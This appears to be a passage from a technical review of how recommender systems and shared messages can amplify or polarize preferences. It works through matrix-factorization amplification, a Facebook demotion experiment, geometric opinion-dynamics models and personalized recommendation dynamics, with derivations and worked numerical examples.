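*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* cites Jiang and colleagues for the claim that preferences may drift to extremes when a recommender maximizes engagement and explores too little. That fits the speeds in the simulation, but Theorem 2 does not give an amount of exploration that would be enough. In other models, such as that of Rossi and colleagues, exploration also changes where preferences end up. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) studied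 a bandit recommender that treats preferences as fixed while its recommendations attract them. They also found that the balance between exploring and exploiting strongly affected long-run preferences, and that more exploitation could polarize them.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to steadily add new items, so that the recommender can limit how often it shows each one. If it shows 5 items per step and each item at most 20 times, it needs one new item every four steps. No interest then moves by more than 0.2 if each showing changes it by at most 0.01. If the pool grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the recommender eventually has to break any such limit, because it runs out of items still under it.

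Interests can keep growing long after the growth stops noticeably changing how often a person clicks. An interest of 5 already means a click probability of 99.3%. After 5,000 steps under the Optimal Oracle, some interests could be near 47, but in practice their click records would look the same as those for an interest of 10.

### Preference amplification in matrix factorization

Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so knowing that a person likes one cycling video doesn't help predict whether they will like another. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object that this leaves out the links between items that collaborative filtering relies on, and that Jiang and colleagues' theorems include no rule for choosing items. Kalimeris and colleagues instead model one person and a matrix factorization recommender with fixed item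 vectors. In today's retrieval systems, separate neural networks usually produce the user and item vectors (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, 2026).

The recommender keeps an estimate $\hat p_t$ of the person's preference vector and estimates their affinity for each item with the score $s = \hat p_t \cdot q$. It predicts that the person will like the item with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. It is a softmax recommender, so it picks items at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta s}$. With two items scoring 1 and 0, it shows the higher-scoring item 62% of the time if $\beta = 0.5$ and 88% of the time if $\beta = 2$.

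The person's true probability of liking the item differs from the prediction:

$$\pi_t(q) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\, a(s)\, r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s\, e^{-s^2}, \quad K \approx 2.33$$

Here $r$ is the drift function, $\gamma$ is the person's sensitivity, a number between 0 and 1, and $a(s)$ is a factor that keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The factor equals $1-\sigma(s)$ for positive scores and $\sigma(s)$ for negative ones. A person with $\gamma = 0.5$ likes an item with score 0.5 with probability 79%, although the recommender predicts 62%. At a score of 2, the actual probability is 88.6% and the prediction is 88.1%. Kalimeris and colleagues chose this shape for the drift function because people with firm opinions seldom change them much.

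After each reaction, the recommender adjusts $\hat p_t$ to reduce its prediction error. The average adjustment is

$$\Delta = \eta_t \sum_q f_t(q)\,\big[\pi_t(q) - \sigma(s_q)\big]\, q$$

where $f_t(q)$ is the probability of showing item $q$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket always has the same sign as the score, so it equals the score times a positive number. Collecting the positive factors into $c_q$ gives

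$$\hat p_t \cdot \Delta = \sum_q c_q\, s_q^2$$

Two results follow if the item vectors span every dimension. First, at a fixed point $\Delta = 0$, so every score must be zero, which happens only when $\hat p_t = 0$. The only fixed point is therefore the one where the recommender estimates that the person is indifferent to everything. Second, for any other $\hat p_t$ the sum is positive, so the adjustment points partly along $\hat p_t$. The norm, or length, of the estimated vector therefore rises at every step, and even an estimate that starts near zero never moves back toward it. Kalimeris and colleagues prove this with the eigenvalues of a matrix, but the idea is the same.

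All of this comes from the assumed drift. With $\gamma = 0$ the predictions are exactly right, the average adjustment is zero, and every vector is a fixed point. Matrix factorization doesn't necessarily amplify preferences by itself. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) compared the genre shares in users' MovieLens ratings with those in the resulting recommendations, without a feedback loop. Two methods based on similar users or similar items amplified the overall preference for action films over romance. Two matrix factorization methods weakened it, pushing both men's and women's shares towards one half. These two also ranked films far less accurately than the best methods, so some of the weakening may come from poor prediction.

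### A rising norm can be a bounded one

The proof allows any sequence of learning rates, including ones under which an estimate rises forever without passing a limit. For example, suppose there is only one item, with item vector 1, and $\gamma = 0.5$. If the learning rate starts at 1 and halves at every update, an estimate that starts at 0.5 keeps rising but never passes 0.85.

With a constant learning rate, the norm eventually exceeds every limit, because each update increases it by at least some fixed positive amount as long as it stays within a bounded range. But the drift function fades so quickly that the growth almost stops. In the one-item example with a constant rate of 1, the estimate reaches 2 after about 55 updates, 3 after about 7,800 and 4 after about 12 million. It grows roughly like $\sqrt{\ln t}$, as slowly as the records of the mean-reverting process above. Kalimeris and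 colleagues leave the speed of divergence open.

Their last theoretical result concerns single items. They state that if the items are decorrelated, meaning that $\sum_q q q^\top$ is the identity matrix, every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves away from zero at each step. But the proof uses a step that is valid only when there are as many items as dimensions, and real systems have far more items. The result fails, for example, for three item vectors at angles of 120 degrees in two dimensions, scaled to meet the condition, with scores 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7. With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 1, one update changes the scores to about 0.66, 0.09 and −0.75. The middle score falls because the adjustment for the first item pulls the estimate away from the second. For decorrelated items in general, the sum of the squared scores does rise.

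In simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues, preferences grew more extreme on average. The simulations used 15 dimensions and four sets of items. Two were synthetic sets of 100,000 items, and the others were 10,208 films from MovieLens and 982 songs from Yahoo. They ran for 200 steps on the synthetic sets and 750 on the real ones. The norm rose in all four, and the predicted probability of a positive reaction moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the others. Recommendations concentrated on the items most similar to the initial estimate, and did so faster when $\beta$ was high. Sensitive users changed the most. The film and song ratings supplied only the item vectors and the starting estimates. The drift function generated all the later reactions, so these runs don't test whether real people drift.

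The figures above use the average adjustment, but a real system learns from individual reactions, so a variation that samples reactions deserves more weight than the main runs. When the simulated recommender updated on 30 sampled reactions per step, the norm still rose, but the narrowing was less evident and varied greatly with the starting point.

In one synthetic set, 1% of items represented problematic content and had high values on every feature. For users whose initial estimates leaned in that direction, the probability of seeing these items kept rising, even when Kalimeris and colleagues reduced their share to 0.1%. The system first recommended ordinary items with similar features, which led to recommendations of the rare items later. Removing most of the problematic content therefore did little for the users most interested in it. Updating the estimated vector more slowly helped more.

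### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues then tested a personalized remedy on a Facebook video recommender. A classifier flagged videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allow. The experiment covered users for whom these videos had made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For the treatment group, the recommender multiplied the scores of flagged videos by 0.1. Each group had 37,000 users, and the experiment ran for three weeks.

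Both groups began with about the same exposure to borderline content. The treatment group then saw progressively less of it than the control group, a statistically significant difference, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. Facebook described this as a positive effect on the user experience.

The experiment is good evidence that demoting this content for heavily exposed users need not reduce engagement. It gives much weaker evidence about preference change, because nobody measured preferences. A lower score reduces exposure directly. The gap may have widened because users lost interest in the flagged videos, but it would also widen if their tastes stayed fixed and the recommender got fewer clicks on those videos and lowered its estimates further.

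The rise in interactions does not fit the model well. If the loop had made these users fonder of borderline videos, replacing the content they liked best should have reduced their positive reactions. The scores may have overstated how much users liked that content, or may have predicted something other than likes and comments, such as watching. To distinguish these possibilities, Facebook could have ended the demotion, shown both groups the same random mix of videos, and compared their reactions.

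### The objection to unbounded interest

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticize both models. They argue that unlimited interest in one type of content is implausible, so a rule that produces it is suspect. Their own update rules, based on psychological findings, keep preferences bounded. They also object that Kalimeris and colleagues let the estimated preferences directly affect the true ones, which may misrepresent what causes preferences to change.

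The objection about the estimates is more damaging, because the person in this model has no tastes apart from the recommender's estimate. In the example above, a person with $\gamma = 0.5$ likes an item with an estimated score of 0.5 with probability 79%. If an engineer changed the stored score to −0.5, the probability would immediately drop to 21%, even though the person had seen nothing new. The theorem is better read as a result about the recommender. If people always react somewhat more strongly than it predicts, its estimates keep growing. The model assumes that people react that way and that exposure causes it.

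Jiang and colleagues partly answer the objection about unlimited interest. They point out that their theorems also hold on a bounded scale if degeneracy means approaching the ends of that scale. An interest that grows without limit then becomes a click probability that approaches 1. But Curmei and colleagues also doubt models in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost with certainty, and changing the scale doesn't remove that prediction.

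A small change to the click rule prevents this unlimited growth. Suppose the interest also fades by a fraction $\kappa$ at each showing. The average change becomes $\delta(2p-1) - \kappa\mu$, and the size of the interest cannot exceed $\delta/\kappa$ in the long run, so the interest is not even weakly degenerate. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.04$, the average change is zero at three points: 0, which is unstable, and about 1.8 and −1.8, which are stable. A person who starts slightly interested and clicks about half the time will most likely end up clicking about 85% of the time. If $\kappa$ is 0.05 or more, zero is the only fixed point, and the loop no longer amplifies interests.

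Mild leanings are therefore still amplified despite the criticism, as long as reinforcement is stronger than forgetting when interest is weak. Preferences can also move far while staying bounded. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model a preference vector that moves towards each item the person chooses and back towards a permanent, inherent profile. They prove that, if the item vectors are short enough, each recommendation policy leads to exactly one fixed point. With the weights in their main experiments, 0.5 for the chosen item and 0.15 for the inherent profile, a person who always chose the same harmless item would end up 77% of the way from their inherent profile to that item.

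## Can a population split when everyone sees the same content?

The models so far follow one person and a recommender that adapts to them. A population can also split when no recommender adapts and everyone receives the same messages, if people react with biased assimilation. In its mild form, people only give more weight to evidence that supports their present view. When the bias is strong, they also move away from content they reject.

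Starnini and colleagues trace a formula for the mild form to Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013). Suppose that an opinion $x$ lies between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and that a share $s$ of the evidence is in favour. For one reader who gives their own opinion a weight of 1, the formula becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t + x_t^{\,b}\, s}{1 + x_t^{\,b}\, s + (1-x_t)^{b}(1-s)}$$

The exponent $b$ is the strength of the bias. Without bias ($b = 0$), the reader moves halfway to the evidence. With $b = 2$ and perfectly balanced evidence, a reader at 0.7 moves to 0.73 and a reader at 0.3 moves to 0.27, so the same evidence moves them further apart. With $b = 1$, balanced evidence moves neither of them.

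On a single issue, balanced evidence can widen an existing disagreement but can't create one. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applies the strong form to several topics at once. In that model, a shared message can also divide people on a topic about which none of them had an opinion.

### One message about several topics

Each person has a preference vector of length one, here written $u$, with one number per topic. A message is an item vector $v$, also of length one, that everyone receives. The update rule is

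$$w = u + \eta\,(u \cdot v)\,v, \qquad u_{\text{new}} = \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

A person moves towards $v$ if their affinity for the message, $u \cdot v$, is positive, and towards $-v$ if it is negative. If it is zero, they stay where they are. The strength of the message is $\eta$, and dividing by $\|w\|$ brings the vector back to length one.

In the paper's main example, $\eta$ is 1 and an advertiser launches a product with the message $v = (0.661, 0, 0, 0.75)$, which ties the product (the fourth number) to the first topic. Suppose the topics are climate policy, school funding and gun laws, and the product is an electric car. Ana, at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), supports climate policy and school funding. Ben, at (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), agrees with her about schools but opposes climate policy. Neither has an opinion about the car.

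Ana's affinity for the message is 0.6 × 0.661 = 0.397. Adding 0.397 times the message to her vector gives (0.863, 0.8, 0, 0.298). Dividing by its length, 1.213, gives her new vector, (0.71, 0.66, 0, 0.25). Ben's affinity is −0.397, and his new vector is (−0.71, 0.66, 0, −0.25). One advertisement has made Ana like the car and Ben dislike it, and the angle between their vectors has grown from about 74 to 97.5 degrees. The table shows what happens if the advertiser repeats the message.

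| Showings | Climate policy (Ana / Ben) | School funding (both) | Car (Ana / Ben) | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 / −0.60 | 0.80 | 0 / 0 | 74° |
| 1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.66 | 0.25 / −0.25 | 97.5° |
| 2 | 0.76 / −0.76 | 0.44 | 0.49 / −0.49 | 128° |
| 5 | 0.69 / −0.69 | 0.06 | 0.72 / −0.72 | 173° |

Hązła and colleagues simulated five showings to 500 people whose opinions were spread evenly over the first three topics, and the population split in the same way. Everyone with a positive affinity moves to $v$, and everyone with a negative affinity moves to $-v$.

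The division between Ana and Ben is a side effect of the advertiser's attempt to sell cars, and it depends on the choice of message. According to Hązła and colleagues' formulas, the best single message for winning over both of them is about (0, 0.61, 0, 0.79), which ties the car to school funding. It would raise both of their opinions of the car to 0.295 and reduce the angle between their opinion vectors to 55 degrees.

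A sender may still prefer the divisive message. Suppose two people start 120 degrees apart and each buys the car if their opinion of it exceeds 0.25. The best message for both raises each opinion only to 0.215, so neither buys. The best message for one person raises that person's opinion to 1/3, the highest value a single message can reach when $\eta$ is 1, and lowers the other's to −0.21. That message makes a sale but pushes the two to 129 degrees apart, whereas the shared message would have brought them to 98 degrees. Hązła and colleagues compare this with an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it.

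### Random messages

No sender needs a goal for the split to occur. Hązła and colleagues prove that if every message points in a direction drawn uniformly at random, then for any two people $i$ and $j$, with probability 1,

$$\|u_i - u_j\| \to 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \|u_i + u_j\| \to 0$$

Any two people end up either in full agreement or holding opposite opinions, for two or more topics and any $\eta > 0$. Both groups' opinions keep changing, because each new message shifts them.

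The proof follows the angle between two people's vectors. A random message is as likely to turn a vector one way as the other, and the turns never carry one person's vector past the other's, so the expected angle after the next message equals the present angle. This makes the angle a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A martingale that stays within fixed limits must converge. The angle must converge to 0 or 180 degrees, because anywhere in between, every new message has some fixed chance of changing it by at least some fixed amount.

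Because the expected angle never changes, a pair that starts at angle $\theta$ ends at opposite poles with probability $\theta/180°$. Under random messages, Ana and Ben would become opposites with probability 41% and agree completely with probability 59%. Average disagreement, measured by angle, doesn't rise. Fewer pairs disagree, but those that do disagree completely.

If a person's starting opinions are as likely to be $u$ as $-u$, the two camps are roughly equal in size, because people who start with exactly opposite opinions end up in opposite camps.

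This kind of polarization is stronger than division on each issue. If every combination of for and against on ten topics is equally common, the population is evenly divided on each topic, yet two people chosen at random agree on about half of them. Political scientists use the term "issue alignment" when a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. The theorem describes the most extreme case, in which two camps disagree about everything.

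### One sender with a plan, or two in competition

Hązła and colleagues also consider a sender who knows everyone's opinions, can send any number of messages, and wants as many people as possible to converge to a target opinion. Whatever the target, the sender can win over at most the largest group whose opinions fit in one open hemisphere, meaning that some vector has a positive affinity with all of them. The best strategy is to repeat a message at the centre of that hemisphere until the group clusters there, then lead the cluster to the target with a few intermediate messages. This can drive everyone else to the opposite pole.

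A sender can't do better because two people who start at exactly $u$ and $-u$ remain opposites after every message. If a group doesn't fit in a hemisphere, the opposite of one member is among the combinations of the others. Leading the others to the target would also lead that opposite there, so the member would end at the other pole.

Finding the best hemisphere is hard when there are many topics. Even if one hemisphere contains 99% of the opinions, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding one with more than 51%, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Reaching half is easy, because at least one of any two opposite hemispheres contains half the opinions or more. The problem is also easy with a small, fixed number of topics. If opinions are spread evenly, repeating a random message does about as well as the best plan.

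Competition between senders doesn't restore variety of opinion. Suppose two senders each have one fixed message and a coin toss decides whose message goes out next. If the messages are less than 90 degrees apart, all opinions converge to the region between them or to the region exactly opposite, except those of the rare people whose affinity for both messages is zero. If the messages are close enough (within about 55 degrees for $\eta = 1$), any two people again end up in full agreement or at opposite poles. Simulations suggest that this also happens at wider angles, as long as the messages aren't perpendicular. Two senders with opposite messages have the same effect as one sender, because $v$ and $-v$ change opinions identically. In this model, then, a feed that follows every message with its opposite divides people as much as a feed that repeats one side.

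### Perpendicular messages and party loyalty

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, examined how much the result depends on the particular rule and on the even spread of random messages. They found that it fails when every message concerns a single topic and each topic is equally likely. With $\eta = 1$, a message about a topic doubles a person's number for that topic relative to their other numbers. If Ana and Ben have only their first two topics, they are 175 degrees apart when climate policy has come up five more times than school funding, 3 degrees apart when school funding has come up five more times than climate policy, and back at 74 degrees when the counts are equal.

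The lead changes like a series of coin tosses, so it returns to zero infinitely often and Ana and Ben never settle. But large leads become more typical over time, so at a late moment the two are almost certainly close to agreement or close to opposition. Gaitonde and colleagues call this weak polarization, unlike the strong polarization in the theorem above. If one topic comes up even slightly more often than the other, its lead grows without limit, and Ana and Ben settle into opposition if the topic is climate or agreement if it is schools.

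Gaitonde and colleagues prove strong polarization for two other rules, under a wide range of random messages that cover all directions. Under one rule, everyone moves towards or away from the message with the same force, however mild their affinity, as voters might respond to a candidate they must either support or reject. Under the "party" rule, the message only sorts people into two sides, and each person then moves towards the people on their own side and away from the others. The population polarizes under this rule if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries. The proofs show that the population has at least a fixed positive chance of polarizing from any starting point, and a general theorem then implies that it is certain to polarize eventually.

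### Random conversations without any messages

Opinions can polarize even without shared messages pushing everyone along the same line. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (Alidou, Baligács and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which, at each step, a random person $i$ hears the opinion of another random person $j$ and updates as if it were a message. Opinions polarize in this model unless the population consists of two groups and every opinion in one is perpendicular to every opinion in the other, in which case the groups never influence each other.

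For two topics, Alidou and colleagues proved that polarization is otherwise certain under any continuous rule with attraction at positive affinity and repulsion at negative affinity. The proof relies on states in which everyone's camp is already clear, meaning that if everyone in one camp were replaced by their exact opposite, all opinions would lie within 90 degrees of each other. From then on, conversations only tighten the camps. Some sequence of conversations, no longer than a fixed maximum, always leads to such a state, and random conversations will eventually contain such a sequence.

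With three or more topics, there is no limit on how long a population can take to polarize, because people can form almost perpendicular clusters that hardly affect each other. With $\eta = 0.1$, two people whose affinity is 0.001 need about 67 conversations with each other to reach an affinity of 0.5, and starting closer to zero takes longer. In a simulation of 100 people on four topics who began in such clusters, the population eventually polarized. The 2024 paper proves that polarization eventually happens only for three people or for rules under which even weak affinities have a strong effect.

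*Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hązła, 2025) resolves the open case for the original rule by proving that the population eventually forms one cluster, with its members at one of two opposite poles. A conversation between two nearly perpendicular people multiplies their tiny affinity by about $1+\eta$, though other people in the clusters can cancel this gain for a while. Over enough conversations, the logarithm of the strongest affinity between clusters rises on average by at least a fixed amount, much like a random walk with a steady upward bias. The affinity between some clusters therefore eventually becomes large, and each time this happens there is a fixed chance that two of them merge. Since there can be no more clusters than topics, repeated merging leaves only one.

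The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, so the process could take far longer than any real population keeps the same members. The theorem also assumes that any two people can talk to each other, so it doesn't cover social networks in which people hear only from their contacts.

### What drives the result

The split depends on people moving away from content they dislike. Hązła and colleagues defend this assumption with a 2018 experiment by Bail and coauthors, in which social media users who followed accounts with opposing views kept their opinions and often became more extreme. They acknowledge other research in which exposure to conflicting views reduced polarization, and say their model doesn't fit those findings.

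When people only talk to each other, a population can split even if repulsion is weaker than attraction. In simulations by Alidou and colleagues, attraction had a strength of 0.9 and repulsion 0.1, and over 1,000 runs the population of 100 still split into two groups that were usually close to half each. There is no proof about the group sizes in this case. When everyone instead sees the same random messages, repulsion this weak cannot keep people opposed. Suppose two people are exact opposites and a message arrives at 45 degrees to one of them. With equal strengths, both turn by the same angle and remain opposites. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, the attracted person turns by 17 degrees and the repelled person by 3, which leaves them 166 degrees apart. Further messages keep disturbing the pair, so they can settle into agreement but never into opposition. A single message that everyone sees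 repeatedly would still divide the population, because even weak repulsion eventually carries people to $-v$.

*When minor issues matter* (2026) models yes-or-no opinions, and the outcome likewise depends on the balance between attraction and repulsion. The model also gives issues unequal weight, and changes in low-weight issues can cause large shifts in the whole population.

**The fixed length of opinions.** Hązła and colleagues interpret the length of one as a budget of importance, meaning that a person who cares more about one topic has less attention for the others. They report that measuring length in two other ways gave similar simulation results. The fixed length has no effect on the angles between people because, as Gaitonde and colleagues note, rescaling once after all the messages gives the same result as rescaling after each one. But without any rescaling, Ana's and Ben's support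 for school funding would stay at 0.8 after five showings, while their opinions on the car and the climate would grow to about 9 in opposite directions. The loss of common ground in the table above therefore comes from the fixed length, and the opposition comes from repulsion.

The geometric model has nothing like the prejudice in Rossi and colleagues' model, which keeps pulling a reader back to their starting opinion. But a population can still split when there is such a pull. *Uniform-in-Time Boltzmann Mean-Field Limits for Anchored Binary Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gives each simulated person a permanent anchor on a single issue. The distribution of opinions started with one peak at the neutral point and developed two peaks under biased assimilation.

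Hązła and colleagues assume that a message can combine any topics. In reality, some topics are linked, such as renewable energy and recycling, and nearly everyone shares some values. Hązła and colleagues leave out shared values because they presume that campaigns will often find divisive topics more attractive, as in the example with the 0.25 threshold. Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Ideological polarization in static networks*, build links between topics into their model and use it to interpret American election surveys. Hązła and colleagues also assume that everyone sees every message, and leave messages for selected subgroups to later work.

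The messages $v$ and $-v$ have the same effect. Hązła and colleagues concede that this may look cynical, but reply that it applies only when a message reverses on every topic at once. An advertisement that presents the same car as an answer to climate regulation, (−0.661, 0, 0, 0.75), has a different effect from the original, leaving Ben liking the car and Ana disliking it.

The symmetry also means that nobody can directly persuade a person who disagrees, which Hązła and colleagues raise as an objection to their own model. Someone at 120 degrees from a message moves to 139 degrees after seeing it once (with $\eta = 1$) and to 157 after seeing it twice. The only way to win them over is through something they already like. A message halfway between the two positions, 60 degrees from each, brings the person to 101 degrees from the original message after one showing and to 83 after two. The original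 message then attracts them.

Hązła and colleagues answer that much persuasion, perhaps all of it, does work this way, by arguing that "x is good, since it is quite like y", where y is something both sides already value. This describes many advertisements well, but it doesn't easily explain why some people change their minds after hearing a plain argument for the other side. Experiments in which chatbots argue with people who disagree with them can test how common that is.

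## What changes when each person gets their own recommendations?

Hązła and colleagues' update rule splits a population when one message reaches both people who agree with it and people who disagree. A personalized recommender can avoid this by showing each person something different that they agree with. Dean and Morgenstern keep the rule but give each person a separate sequence of items, then study how one person's preferences change and how far the recommender can control them.

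As before, a person at $p$ who sees item $q$ moves to $p + \eta c\,q$, rescaled to length one, where $c = p \cdot q$ is the affinity. The step size either stays constant at $\eta$ or shrinks over time as $\eta/(t+s)$, which represents people whose tastes become harder to shift the more they have seen.

### One item, shown again and again

Suppose the recommender always shows the same item. Before rescaling, the new vector's inner product with $q$ is $(1+\eta)c$, and its squared length is

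$$1 + 2\eta c^2 + \eta^2 c^2 = 1 + \big[(1+\eta)^2 - 1\big]c^2$$

The new affinity $c'$ is the inner product divided by the length. Squaring it, inverting it and subtracting 1 leaves a simple rule:

$$\frac{1}{c'^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^2}\left(\frac{1}{c^2} - 1\right)$$

The quantity $1/c^2 - 1$ is the squared tangent of the angle between the person and the item, and each showing divides that tangent by $1+\eta$, so $t$ showings multiply the quantity by $(1+\eta)^{-2t}$. The paper's proposition gives the exponent as $-t$, which would make the change take twice as long, but its proof has $-2t$, which agrees with the derivation here.

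With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting affinity of $c = 0.20$, $1/c^2 - 1$ falls from 24 to 3.57 after 10 showings, which corresponds to an affinity of 0.47. The affinity reaches 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40. Its sign never changes, so someone who starts at −0.20 moves to −0.47, −0.81 and −0.99, approaching the exact opposite of the item.

Shrinking steps don't prevent this. With $\eta = s = 1$, the tangent after $t$ showings is $1/(t+1)$ of its original value, which still tends to zero. The person's preferences would stop partway only if sensitivity faded faster, for example as $1/t^2$.

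### Why high affinity is easy to get

Because people come to like what they see, a recommender that maximizes affinity gains little from learning which items suit each person at the start. In the example, showing the poorly matched item forever gives a total regret of about 12. If tastes were fixed, the regret would be 0.8 per round, or 800 over 1,000 rounds. An item with a starting affinity of 0.90 has a total regret of about 0.6. Over 1,000 rounds, the average affinity is 0.988 for the poor match and 0.999 for the good one.

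Dean and Morgenstern prove that total regret never exceeds $C(1/c_0^2 - 1)$, where $c_0$ is the starting affinity and $C = (1+\eta)^2/(\eta^2+2\eta)$ for a constant step. The bound is 138 in the example, far above the true total, but it doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Over many rounds, any item with positive starting affinity therefore does nearly as well as the best one. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that these dynamics reward recommenders that learn very little about people and change their preferences instead.

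When the right hemisphere is unknown, a recommender can find it with an explore-then-commit algorithm. The algorithm needs two items that point away from each other ($q_1 \cdot q_2 < 0$), one that the person likes and one that they dislike. It picks one by coin toss, shows it a fixed number of times and adds up the noisy reactions. If the total is negative, it switches permanently to the other item, and otherwise it stays with the first. The trial lasts $\sigma^2 \ln T / a^2$ rounds, where $T$ is the total number of recommendations, $\sigma$ is the noise in the reactions, and $a$ is the smallest absolute value among the two starting affinities and $q_1 \cdot q_2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $a = 0.2$, the trial lasts about 43 rounds. The expected regret grows only logarithmically with $T$.

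When the algorithm tries the item a person dislikes, each showing pushes the person further away from it. The two items point away from each other, so the person's affinity for the other one stays positive. But the showings the algorithm uses to detect a mild dislike also strengthen it. With $\eta = 0.1$, 43 showings turn an affinity of −0.20 into −0.997, which is almost the strongest dislike the model allows.

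### Mode collapse

If each person keeps getting the item closest to their starting preferences, their preferences converge to it. The population's final preferences then depend on its starting preferences and on the catalogue, the set of items available. For example, if 360 people have preferences on two topics that point in 360 directions, one degree apart, a catalogue of four items 90 degrees apart leaves four groups of about 90 people with identical tastes. With 36 evenly spaced items, there are 36 groups and nobody moves more than 5 degrees.

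Dean and Morgenstern use "mode collapse" to mean the loss of variety in preferences around each item. Mode collapse is local, whereas polarization concerns the whole population. Mode collapse produces two opposed camps only if the catalogue's items form two opposed groups, as they do in Rossi and colleagues' catalogue, which has articles only at −1 and +1.

The catalogue can determine whether Ana and Ben move closer together or further apart. Their preference vectors for climate policy and school funding, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), start 74 degrees apart. If the closest item for both is purely about schools, at (0, 1), they end in complete agreement. If the catalogue instead offers (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), each gets the item on their own side, and they end 106 degrees apart. In both cases, they receive only content they like.

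### Keeping preferences where they started

Because high affinity is weak evidence that a recommender serves people well, Dean and Morgenstern turn to their other measure of reward, which is how close people's current preferences are to their original ones.

As in the earlier example, repeating one item fails by this measure unless it matches the person exactly. Even an item with a starting affinity of 0.95 leads to a regret of about 500 over 10,000 rounds. A mixture of items can do much better.

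A person likes documentaries and has no preference between history and nature. The first number in their preference vector measures how much they like documentaries, and the second runs from nature (negative) to history (positive), so they start at (1, 0). The catalogue has only history documentaries at (0.8, 0.6) and nature documentaries at (0.8, −0.6). If the recommender shows only history, the person becomes a history enthusiast at (0.8, 0.6). If it tosses a coin each time to choose between the two, the pulls towards history and nature cancel out.

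To see where a mixture leads in general, write the update before rescaling as $(I + \eta\, qq^\top)\,p$, where $qq^\top$ is the matrix that turns $p$ into $(p \cdot q)\,q$. If the recommender draws item $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the average update multiplies $p$ by $I + \eta\Sigma$, with

$$\Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top$$

An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the stretch factor. Each average update multiplies the part of $p$ along an eigenvector by $1 + \eta\lambda$, so the part with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest. After rescaling, the other parts shrink toward zero, and the person's preferences converge to this dominant eigenvector or its opposite. Oja's method, a standard algorithm for finding the main direction of variation in a stream of data, works the same way.

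For the coin toss between history and nature, the average is

$$\Sigma = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & 0\\ 0 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

The dominant eigenvector is (1, 0), exactly where the person began, although the catalogue has no item there.

Preferences settle at that point only if the step size shrinks. With a constant $\eta$ of 0.1, each documentary turns this person's vector by up to about 3 degrees, and the vector hovers around its starting point, typically about 10 degrees away. The resulting loss is about 0.02 per round, compared with 0.2 for showing only history or only nature. Strictly alternating between the two would do better, keeping the vector within 2.6 degrees of its starting point. The balance of the items holds the preferences in place, and random draws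 are one way to achieve it.

### What the catalogue must contain

Dean and Morgenstern work out when a recommender can make a chosen vector $v$ the dominant eigenvector. They first reverse every item that points away from $v$, since an item and its opposite have the same effect on preferences. The vector $v$ must then equal a sum of these items with nonnegative weights $w_i$. The recommender shows item $i$ with probability proportional to $w_i/|q_i \cdot v|$. In a model with 50 dimensions, a typical $v$ can require as many as 50 different items.

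This makes $v$ an eigenvector, but not necessarily the dominant one. If the only documentaries in the catalogue were more specialized ones, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), choosing between them by coin toss would give eigenvalues of 0.36 for (1, 0) and 0.64 for (0, 1). The person would end up devoted to history and averse to nature, or the reverse, depending on which topic happened to come up more at the start. A balanced feed can therefore create a strong preference that the person didn't have before.

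To rule this out, it is enough that each item in use satisfies

$$w_i \sum_j |q_i \cdot q_j| \le |q_i \cdot v|$$

The original catalogue just passes, with 0.8 on both sides, while the specialized one fails, with 1.07 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The recommender needs items reasonably close to the target on each side. Convex optimization, a family of efficient numerical methods, can find suitable probabilities and maximize the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, which speeds up convergence.

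The regret bound needs one more condition, that no two items in use point away from each other, and none points away from $v$ or $p_0$. With shrinking steps and probability $1 - \delta$, the regret is then at most

$$R(T) \le 4e^2 (s+2)\left(1 + \ln\frac{T+s}{s}\right) + T\,\|v - p_0\|$$

If the recommender's target is exactly right ($v = p_0$), regret grows only logarithmically. Any error in its estimate of $p_0$ adds a fixed amount to the regret bound in every round.

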